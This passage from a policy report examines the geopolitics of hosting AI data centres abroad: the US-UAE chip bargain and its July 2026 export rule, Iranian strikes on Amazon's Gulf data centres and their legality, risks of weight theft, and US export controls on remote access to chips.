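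Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country or coordinated group hosting a meaningful share of the world's compute could gain power like that of OPEC, the group of oil exporters that coordinates its members' production. They think even a single-digit share could inflict "real costs" if the hosts could credibly take it offline. They also point out that AI services can't be stockpiled. Countries therefore couldn't hold emergency reserves of them, as industrial countries agreed to do with oil after the 1973 crisis.

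The strongest objection is that most hosts, unlike oil exporters, don't own what they would withhold. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes governments that provide land and electricity while foreign firms keep the chips and models, and predicts that this will last for a decade or more. The Carnegie paper also acknowledges that a host doesn't automatically control the models on its soil.

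Withholding compute also costs more than withholding oil. An exporter that pumps less today can sell the same oil later, perhaps at a higher price, but unused computing time can't be sold later, and the chips keep ageing. A group of hosts that withheld compute would all have to bear that loss, and each would have a reason to stop withholding and attract the others' tenants.

New supply would also make up for a withdrawal quickly. If the world's stock of compute grows as fast as chip sales have, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, it expands by 5 percent in about three weeks, so taking 5 percent offline would set the world back by roughly three weeks. The harm would be greater than that suggests, because customers have already claimed most of the new chips and the companies that lost their sites would have to outbid them.

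A host can more plausibly threaten a particular company than the world market. A host with 1 percent of the world's compute could still hold a large part of one developer's capacity, including the only cluster big enough for its next model. Brookings warns that such a host could gain leverage over American decisions in a diplomatic crisis, and that the cost of moving would make this leverage hard to undo. It considers concentration on the scale of Taiwan's chip industry unlikely, but a developer that trains its best model at a single foreign site is vulnerable even if most of the industry is elsewhere.

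## What did the United States and the United Arab Emirates give each other?

An Emirati company is building one of the largest AI projects outside the United States, a data centre campus near Abu Dhabi, with American partners and chips. The UAE provided money, land and electricity, and promised to keep its AI industry away from China. The United States supplied the chips and later gave the UAE an export status that it mostly reserves for military allies. Little is publicly known about the terms, so the best evidence of who gained is the licences Washington granted, the rule it wrote in July 2026 and the buildings now on the site.

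### From Microsoft's stake to the May 2025 framework

The bargain began with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI firm in which Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, so a deal with the firm was close to a deal with the state. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* treats the UAE as a test case of a country trying to balance relations with the United States and China. G42 pledged to divest from China to win American trust and investment, according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank.

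Even with Microsoft's money, G42 could get advanced chips only if the Commerce Department licensed their export. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* recounts that the Biden administration's last chip rules put the Gulf states in a middle tier with limited access. The Trump administration scrapped those rules in May 2025. That same month, Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation.

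The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the core of the exchange. The UAE would cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In return it would get Nvidia chips and other advanced technology. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* puts the number of chips at up to 500,000. With the concessions of July 2026 added, the two sides' contributions look like this:

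| The UAE gave or promised | The United States gave or promised |
|---|---|
| An end to AI ties with China | Access to up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips |
| Matching investment in American AI infrastructure | American partners for the Abu Dhabi campus |
| Tighter controls on sensitive American technology | A better export status, with licence-free chips for named buyers |

The Emirati promises are hard to check. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were present in the UAE when the governments made the deal, according to KSL, and a source had told Reuters that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China through several countries, including the UAE. A promise to cut "AI ties" could cover every Chinese cloud company in the country or only G42 and the state's own projects.

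The investment figures are even harder to interpret. The New Lines Institute (2026) cites a White House fact sheet that lists $200 billion in new deals and an earlier Emirati pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years. The pledge would average $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. It covers much more than AI and looks too large to take literally.

### The campus and its first chips

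The planned campus would have a capacity of 5 gigawatts. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that at full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. G42 leads the project, and the first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* quotes an unnamed American official who thought the deal could put the world's most powerful AI training site of 2029 in the UAE.

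Chips arrived much more slowly than the announcements had suggested. The first licences came in early October 2025, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. They covered chips for data centres that American companies run in the UAE. None of the chips would go to G42, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware.

G42 had to wait until 19 November, when Commerce allowed it to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, 7 percent of the 500,000 in the May agreement. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, notes that the approval depended on strict security and reporting requirements. A rack of 72 chips draws roughly 135 kilowatts, so 35,000 would need about 65 megawatts, a third of the campus's first 200 megawatts.

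Construction has kept closer to schedule. In December 2026 Khazna, G42's data-centre company, finished the two buildings that will hold those first 200 megawatts, as Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports. Engineers have begun commissioning the site, testing its power and cooling before customers use it. These buildings make up 4 percent of the planned campus. The rest may be spread across several sites, because Emirati officials began revising the layout after Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf.

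### The rule of 10 July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced much of this case-by-case licensing with a standing list of approved buyers. The change, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, relies on the way American export law sorts countries into groups. The UAE had been in two of the D groups, which face extra restrictions: D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, which concerns missiles. Commerce removed it from both and added it to A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without a licence.

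The other members of A:5 are NATO countries and other allies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the UAE is the only A:5 member outside the multilateral export-control regimes, in which governments coordinate which exports they restrict. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in A:5.

The move would have freed AI chips almost completely if Commerce had stopped there. On paper the most advanced chips need a licence everywhere, but Commerce enforces this only in some of the D groups, including D:4, and for companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Once the UAE left D:4, most buyers there would have needed no licence. Commerce therefore wrote the requirement back in for the UAE by name, and then exempted these buyers:

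- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, another company in the group
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

A shipment is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Any other company in the UAE still needs a licence, or can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review licence applications, have no role in these decisions under the rule. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but Commerce intends to "favorably review" licence applications for its chips and servers.

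The US Commerce Department expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, but the change is larger than that sounds because a single approval can cover tens of thousands of chips.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless Commerce gives notice otherwise. Commerce says that if the two companies have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. It does not define the phrase, which could mean a new legal headquarters, American majority ownership or something looser. Five days after the rule came out, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. With no written test, Commerce could decide that even a small sale was enough, though such a sale wouldn't make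 G42 American in any ordinary sense.

If the UAE's leading AI company really became American, Washington would gain a home government's authority over it, and with that some control of the campus. Abu Dhabi would keep the land and the power supply. The UAE would have given up part of its hold over the company in exchange for a reliable supply of chips.

### What Washington got in return

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States received for relaxing its controls. Before the rule, they write, only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42, so Washington still held most of what the UAE wanted. The Commerce Department had also been pressing the UAE about its investment pledges. In May 2025, Phillips-Robins (2025) proposed in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries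 Are Any Good* that the Gulf deals be judged by whether Trump used America's considerable leverage to reduce the risks.

The Commerce Department's announcement supports the critics. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), published by the department's export-control bureau, BIS, states that the UAE "reaffirmed" its investment commitments of May 2025, including matching investment in American AI infrastructure. Those commitments were already a year old, and the announcement lists no new Emirati concession on AI. If matching means investing a dollar in the United States for each dollar invested at home, Stargate UAE alone would require $30 billion. The announcement gives no total for what the UAE has invested so far.

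The administration's reasons are mainly military and commercial. It cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the 2026 strikes on Iran. It also credits the UAE with leading the region in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and it keeps an export control officer there to watch for diversion.

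These reasons partly answer the critics, who look in AI policy for what the United States got in return, when Washington may have been rewarding the UAE for help in a war. The administration could value an ally's support against Iran more than another investment pledge. But that support better justifies the rule's treatment of military goods and satellites than its exemption of G42, a commercial company, from chip licences.

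The main security worry is that Chinese customers could use the chips without importing them. According to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), the rule doesn't prevent foreign clients from renting Emirati computing power remotely, and American control now depends more on checking users and sites than on prior permission. Freifeld reports that officials in the administration had disagreed over G42's licences, partly because of the company's potential Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told her that the new system no longer allows for that debate.

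G42 answers that its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, governs how it uses the chips. It says the system is approved under Commerce guidelines, in a statement carried by AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, dismissed some commentary on the rule as "inaccurate" and argued that the change will strengthen AI security. G42 has good commercial reasons to keep Washington's trust, but the rule itself does not apply the November licence's reporting conditions to chips exported without a licence. Outsiders would have to rely on the company or on the framework's security terms, which the American Security Project calls unclear.

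Another objection concerns President Trump's family business. In May 2025 the family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, announced that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee cite a Bloomberg estimate that the money backing the currency could earn $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, says Sheikh Tahnoon secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty. She called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the export rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report.

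None of this proves that the payments shaped the rule, but it makes the UAE a less reliable guide for other hosts. If private ties helped, a country that offers only land and electricity should expect less than the UAE got.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, began with a similar deal. It also pledged to divest from China, and in November 2025 Commerce allowed it to buy up to 35,000 chips, the same number as G42. Some had arrived by December, according to Leber and colleagues. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). But Saudi Arabia got no upgrade in July 2026, and Humain still needs licences, so large building plans and a break with China were evidently not enough. The UAE's part in the war may explain the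 difference, as the administration's reasons imply, but so may Abu Dhabi's longer relationship with Microsoft and its financial links to the Trump family.

### Whose leverage grew

In 2025 the United States had a much stronger position than the UAE. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* pointed out that only the United States could supply advanced chips at scale, since export controls on chipmaking tools limited what Chinese firms could produce. Washington also had to approve each large purchase, so it could ask for something in return each time. The need for approval could also delay the UAE, as when G42 waited six months for its first one. When officials from both countries met during the Gulf crisis, they discussed ways to make licensing more predictable, according to UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*.

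The July rule gave the UAE much of that predictability, which is the best evidence that its bargaining position improved. Commerce can no longer hold up a shipment to G42 by leaving an application unanswered. The UAE's finished buildings also have some bargaining value because many AI companies can't find enough powered sites.

But those buildings expose the UAE to hold-up too, because its own company sank its money first and the buildings earn little until they have chips. An exemption from licensing doesn't guarantee delivery either. Il Foglio notes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, has warned that the shortage has no immediate solution, so Nvidia has plenty of other customers.

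The UAE's bargaining position will improve again once the chips are running. At the Carnegie paper's rates, the first two buildings could earn almost $400 million a month when full, and the tenants would not want to lose that income. But the UAE would still need American replacements as the chips age.

The war gave Washington a reason to reward the UAE and made the UAE more dependent on American protection. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* describes a hope in the Gulf that Washington will defend countries that become critical partners of American AI companies. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies". Because the UAE needs American protection so badly, it is poorly placed to threaten the American data centres it hosts.

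The UAE gained more bargaining power than the United States did between May 2025 and December 2026, but it remains the weaker side. Washington gave up its easiest way of applying pressure but can restore it. Commerce issued the July rule without public comment, under a legal exemption that it could use again to reverse the change. The deadline of 6 April 2027 will be a good test of how much leverage Washington still has. If Commerce renews G42's approval without a real change in ownership or a new concession, a temporary favour to the UAE will have become nearly permanent.

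## Can data centres abroad be defended?

Owners and governments can make a data centre harder to destroy and its loss easier to bear, but they can't make it safe from an enemy with many drones and missiles. The best evidence comes from the Gulf, where Iran began attacking Amazon's data centres on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with it. A foreign site also faces less visible dangers, such as theft, and one of the main protections against bombs makes theft easier.

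### The attacks on Amazon

Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two data centres in the UAE owned by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck a UAE site and caused sparks and fire. By the afternoon of 2 March it was blaming drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026).

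Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that an accident such as a fire in one zone leaves the others running. AWS had three zones in the UAE, and the attack severely impaired two of them. It stopped 25 services and caused problems in 34 more, according to heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that people in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps.

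The disruption lasted for months. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, The Free Press Journal reports, and *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes another damaging strike at the start of April. On 30 April, an AWS notice still described its UAE region as "unable to reliably support customer applications" (quoted in w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026). A ceasefire began on 17 June and collapsed in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) notes that nobody could verify this, and the Guards had already claimed in April to have destroyed Amazon's centre there.

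On 15 September AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening.

The damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Separate zones work well against accidents, which usually affect one place at a time, but an enemy can choose to hit several. Customers with copies in another country were much better protected. An AI company can protect its model weights in the same way, but backing up tens of thousands of chips would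 mean buying a second set.

### What Iran said it was attacking

Iran first gave a military reason for the attack. State television said that the Guards had attacked the centres to identify how they supported enemy military and intelligence work. According to Lawfare, Iran argued that the US military had used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

In later explanations, the Guards cited retaliation. The Express Tribune's *IRGC says 'attacked, destroyed' Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain* (2026) reports that they called their April strike a "first practical warning" and threatened other companies if "assassinations" continued. In July they said they were answering an American attack on a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026).

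*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests other motives for the strikes: hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their scarce air-defence missiles and damaging companies that drive the US stock market. These would apply whatever the servers were used for, so a data centre with no military customers might still have been an attractive target.

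Around the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 technology companies as targets, including Nvidia, Oracle and G42. On 3 April, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first phase of G42's Abu Dhabi campus (The Next Web, 2026). He said that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, energy and communications companies in the region with American shareholders would face "complete destruction", in Tom's Guide's translation. Iran had not carried out the threat by June, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

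### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

The United States and Israel also attacked data centres, reportedly bombing at least two in Tehran on 5 March. The same law applies to both sides, whoever started the war. It treats a data centre as civilian unless the building meets the definition of a military objective. Just Security's analysis amounts to four steps:

1. The building must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. For a data centre this usually depends on what it is doing now or will do in future.
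2. Destroying or disabling it must offer the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A merely possible advantage is not enough.
3. An attacker in doubt must presume that the building is civilian.
4. Even against a military objective, the attacker must take feasible precautions, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

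The first step depends on whether "the specific facility, at the specific moment" is serving military operations, as the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026). Amazon supplies cloud services to the Pentagon, but that does not make every Amazon building a target. A site that once trained a military AI model is not a target for that reason alone, but a site running the model during the war probably is. A backup elsewhere does not make the site civilian again, though it reduces the advantage of hitting it.

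Nobody has published evidence that the Amazon sites were doing military work. The United States normally requires its cloud contractors to keep government data inside the country or on military premises, so Just Security doubts that the Gulf sites stored much of it. It says they more likely ran AI for regional operations in which delay matters, but it has no evidence of that either.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) claims that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data, because American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS. This suggests that the military relied on AWS somewhere, but not that it used the Gulf data centres.

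Legal scholars disagree about how firmly to condemn the strikes. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call them likely war crimes. Just Security concludes that they were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but says the public facts do not allow a final judgment. Iran's own explanation counts against it, because an attacker has to establish a building's military role before bombing it and cannot lawfully attack to find out.

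### When soldiers and civilians share the servers

Suppose an army rents a tenth of the servers in a building, and a hospital group and a bank rent the rest. If the army's work meets the test, the whole building becomes a military objective, because a missile can't hit only one tenant's racks. The attacker's obligations to the other tenants are disputed.

The United States and Israel hold that an indivisible building counts as military in its entirety, so the attacker need not weigh damage to the hospital's servers, but the International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees. The attacker would also have to consider disabling the army's servers by narrower means, such as a cyber operation, if it could. Under both views, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths and injuries, such as those caused when the hospital loses systems that keep patients alive. Customers' trouble in reaching their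 bank accounts does not count unless it leads to physical harm.

Moffet and Travers take a stricter view, arguing that bombing a mostly civilian data centre would probably be indiscriminate even if an army used part of it. They rely on the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, which condemns attacking a whole data centre when the attacker could have singled out the military servers. Their argument is strong where a narrower attack was possible, but weaker where the attacker had only missiles.

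States at war also have a duty to protect their own civilians by keeping military work away from them where feasible. South Korea has a separate defence data centre, so civilian services were unaffected when North Korea attacked the centre in 2017. Amazon makes self-contained units that the Pentagon can install away from the company's commercial sites. Where separation is impractical, Just Security suggests at least keeping military work out of buildings that hold health or banking data. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds it unsettled how far this duty extends and how states and companies should divide the work of meeting it.

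Stargate UAE could face this problem. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the site will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced AI models. If those agencies include the armed forces, a bank using the same building could lose much of its legal protection in the UAE's next war.

### Spreading out and digging in

In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in September 2026, six people said the UAE was quietly redesigning the Abu Dhabi campus. The original plan put 5 gigawatts on a single site of 26 square kilometres. The first phase would still go ahead there with extra protection, but the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering building some of them underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new design also included jamming equipment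 and interceptors for drones and missiles, and would probably add blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under "continuous review". Its data-centre company finished the first two buildings in December. That is consistent with both G42's account and that of the sources, who expected the first phase to continue. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

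Splitting the campus into several sites limits what one successful attack can destroy. If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts equally among five sites, losing one would remove a fifth of the total. But the UAE would then have five sites to defend, all within range of the same missiles, and separating the chips would make large training runs harder.

Building a data centre underground protects its chips better than the power and cooling they need. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) reports that Iran struck a Kuwaiti power and desalination plant on 18 July, and that it had begun firing fast, manoeuvrable missiles to get past American defences. Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply.

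Even a small risk of destruction matters to the business case. Stargate UAE's announced price is equivalent to about $3 billion per 100 megawatts. Rebuilding a site of that size would take nearly two years, and the delay would cost another $1 billion at the rate the Carnegie model uses for the United States. In the same model, the UAE's advantage over the United States is worth about $350 million. A 9 percent chance of losing the site once in its twelve-year life, or less than 1 percent a year, would cancel that advantage. The estimate ignores partial damage, the age of the chips and the price of the defences, but the risk is real, since Iran damaged three Amazon sites in a couple of days.

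### Theft and the other risks abroad

Physical attack is one of four risks that Brookings finds in building the most advanced AI data centres overseas. Each has at least a partial remedy:

| Risk | How it does harm | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and sabotage | Spies, criminals or insiders copy valuable files, damage systems or gain hidden access | Restrict access and keep the best models at home |
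| Jurisdiction | The host's authorities compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates | Agree on legal immunity or keep sensitive work elsewhere |
| Dependency | The host uses the cost of moving as leverage in a dispute | Keep spare capacity in other countries |
| Physical attack | An enemy destroys the site or its power supply | Harden and disperse the site |

Brookings treats a data centre's physical safety as something that no agreement with the host country can guarantee, because a host that promises not to search the site or raise its taxes still can't promise that another country won't bomb it.

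Theft of model weights could do more lasting harm than the bombing of a data centre, because the owner can rebuild a destroyed cluster but can't make stolen weights secret again. The thief gets the result of an expensive training run and may be able to remove the model's safeguards. Brookings lists faster progress by America's rivals, especially China, among the possible consequences.

Insiders are hard to guard against because they need some access to do their jobs. A data centre depends on guards, electricians and technicians as well as the engineers who manage its software. Abroad, a local operator may hire many of them, and the host's intelligence service may be able to pressure them or their families. An owner can reduce the danger by giving each person as little access as possible, requiring two people for sensitive tasks and keeping records that local staff can't alter. These measures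 don't help much if the people who check the records are also working for the thief.

Spreading a model across several sites gives the company some protection against missiles but makes the weights easier to steal. A company that serves one model from five sites usually needs at least five copies of the weights and five sets of staff, which gives thieves more places to try. An older model that answers customers' questions can run in many places at moderate risk, but a company has good reason to keep its newest weights in a few closely guarded buildings.

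Data centres can also be sabotaged through computer networks. Help Net Security points out that intrusions into cooling and power controls leave less evidence of who was responsible than a physical strike does. A threat to retaliate loses force if the government making it can't identify the attacker.

### Who has to protect the site?

The host state has the first responsibility for defending a data centre, since it controls the police and the airspace. Leeds Beckett University (2026) considers whether Amazon could seek compensation for the strikes under investment treaties, many of which promise foreign investors "full protection and security". Tribunals have generally read that phrase as a duty of reasonable care, so a host that tried to shoot down the drones and failed would probably owe no compensation.

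Companies can pay for concrete, generators and guards, but air defence is normally a government's job. UNIDIR notes that commercial data centres are not equipped for military threats, and that many are the size of small cities, which makes them hard to hide and very expensive to protect.

The host may also look to a stronger ally or patron for protection, and a treaty is the firmest basis for that. Norway belongs to NATO, whose members have agreed to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. This commitment covers the data centre in Narvik. But each ally decides what action it considers necessary, and the treaty doesn't require any ally to station air defences at a particular site.

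American troops near a site offer a different kind of protection, because they may bring air defences and an enemy that hits them risks a much larger war. But they also attract attacks. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. In July Iran attacked American facilities in Bahrain, Jordan and Saudi Arabia within about two days. The troops' presence creates no legal duty to defend a nearby data centre, and their commander may need the interceptors for the base.

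Some Gulf governments can only hope that Washington will defend countries that its AI companies depend on. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, but that status does not by itself commit Washington to defend it. The hope could still prove justified. Brookings warns that the United States may take on new commitments to defend training clusters if those that are slow to replace become concentrated abroad, and it compares them to Taiwan's chip factories. A quarrel between a host and its neighbour would then threaten American computing power, and Washington could be drawn into a war it would otherwise have avoided.

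So far the evidence is stronger that hosting can draw a country into its patron's war. Zolfaghari threatened a site in Abu Dhabi over what the United States might do to Iranian power plants, a decision the UAE did not control. The strike on Kuwait's desalination plant was probably a response to an alleged American strike on one in Iran. These countries also host American forces, and Washington credits the UAE with a key role in its operation against Iran. Iran therefore had other reasons to attack, but the data centres gave it more American property to hit.

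UNIDIR raises the possibility that the danger could reach neutral states. If an army runs its AI on servers in a distant country, its enemy has a reason to attack that country. A host could lower this risk by banning military work from its data centres and letting outsiders check compliance. The ban would weaken any legal case for attacking the data centres, but it might not deter an enemy that wanted revenge for a bombed power plant.

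## How do American export controls reach data centres in other countries?

American export law continues to apply to an AI chip after its first sale. A Malaysian data centre that bought its chips legally can break that law years later by passing them to a prohibited buyer. Since November 2026, it can also break the law by renting too much of the chips' computing power to Chinese companies, even if the chips never move and the Malaysian government does not object.

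### How the law follows a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. Shipping a chip from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and it generally needs a licence if shipping the same chip from the United States to that destination would. Handing a chip to a new user within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer, which can also need a licence.

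The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad, including Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan. It covers a foreign-made item if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory that depends on equipment derived from such technology. The Commerce Department introduced a version for advanced computing chips in October 2022. This version covers nearly all such chips, because hardly any factory can make them without American tools.

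Other controls depend on the buyer. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence for goods that other companies in the same country can buy without one. Licences can carry conditions, such as the reporting requirements Commerce attached to G42's chips in 2025. Commerce has also offered foreign data centres "validated end user" status, so that they don't need separate licences. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security asks applicants to show that they have credible physical, cyber and staff security, respect human rights and have no ties to foreign armed forces or military intelligence.

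Under the headquarters test, the controls on AI chips depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent company is based, so a company cannot avoid them by opening an office abroad. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese, and selling it advanced chips requires a licence even if the chips will stay in Singapore.

The United States can prosecute people who come within its reach, but its everyday power over a foreign operator comes from its control over future chip supplies. An operator placed on the Entity List may be unable to replace its chips.

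### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to control how much AI computing power each country could build up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
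|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 close partners, including Norway, Japan and the Netherlands | No national cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Malaysia, Singapore, the UAE and Portugal | About 50,000 H100-class chips per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| Third | China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo | Almost no access |

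American cloud companies could win approval to build in middle-tier countries without using up these caps. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in first-tier countries, including the United States, with no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

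The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the country quotas covered mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" and risked undermining American leadership. Several partner governments also objected. In May 2025, days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

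The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, although Commerce enforced licence requirements only for certain restricted countries and for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Exporters had to rely on Commerce's guidance, including a statement of 31 May 2026, to learn which requirements it still enforced.

### Why Chinese companies could rent what they couldn't buy

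Under these rules a Chinese company couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips, but it could rent them in someone else's data centre. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014. BIS held that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, because the customer received no hardware or controlled software. That made sense when cloud computing was a minor business, but by the 2020s it let a developer in Beijing train a model on chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, without anyone breaking American law.

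Diversion is a separate problem, and was always illegal. It means physically moving chips to China after declaring them for another country. American officials often raise diversion and rental to Chinese customers together because both concern the same countries and sometimes the same companies, but an operator that rented to such customers before November 2026 was not necessarily smuggling chips.

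### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends export controls to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country in Group D:5. That group contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

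Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

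1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The 760 H100s needed to reach the threshold draw roughly one megawatt, including power for cooling and networking. A 100-megawatt site would reach it by renting about 1 percent of its capacity to a Chinese company. A few hundred of Nvidia's newer chips would also be enough. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours, on chips about as fast as H100s for this work. A cluster just under the threshold could complete the same training in about five months. The rule still lets Chinese companies run small projects and repeat older ones slowly.

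Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between buildings, because the rule counts together data centres that share work over a network. They also can't rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

For a Malaysian-owned operator the rule works like this:

1. The seller needs a licence to send it advanced chips at all, because Malaysia is one of five countries where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The others are Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.
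2. The seller has to investigate whether the data centre will serve Chinese companies above the threshold, including companies with indirect Chinese owners. Export law counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so not asking is no defence.
3. If the operator takes on such customers later, it needs a licence of its own, even if it had no part in the original sale.
4. If it already had such customers before the rule, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions".

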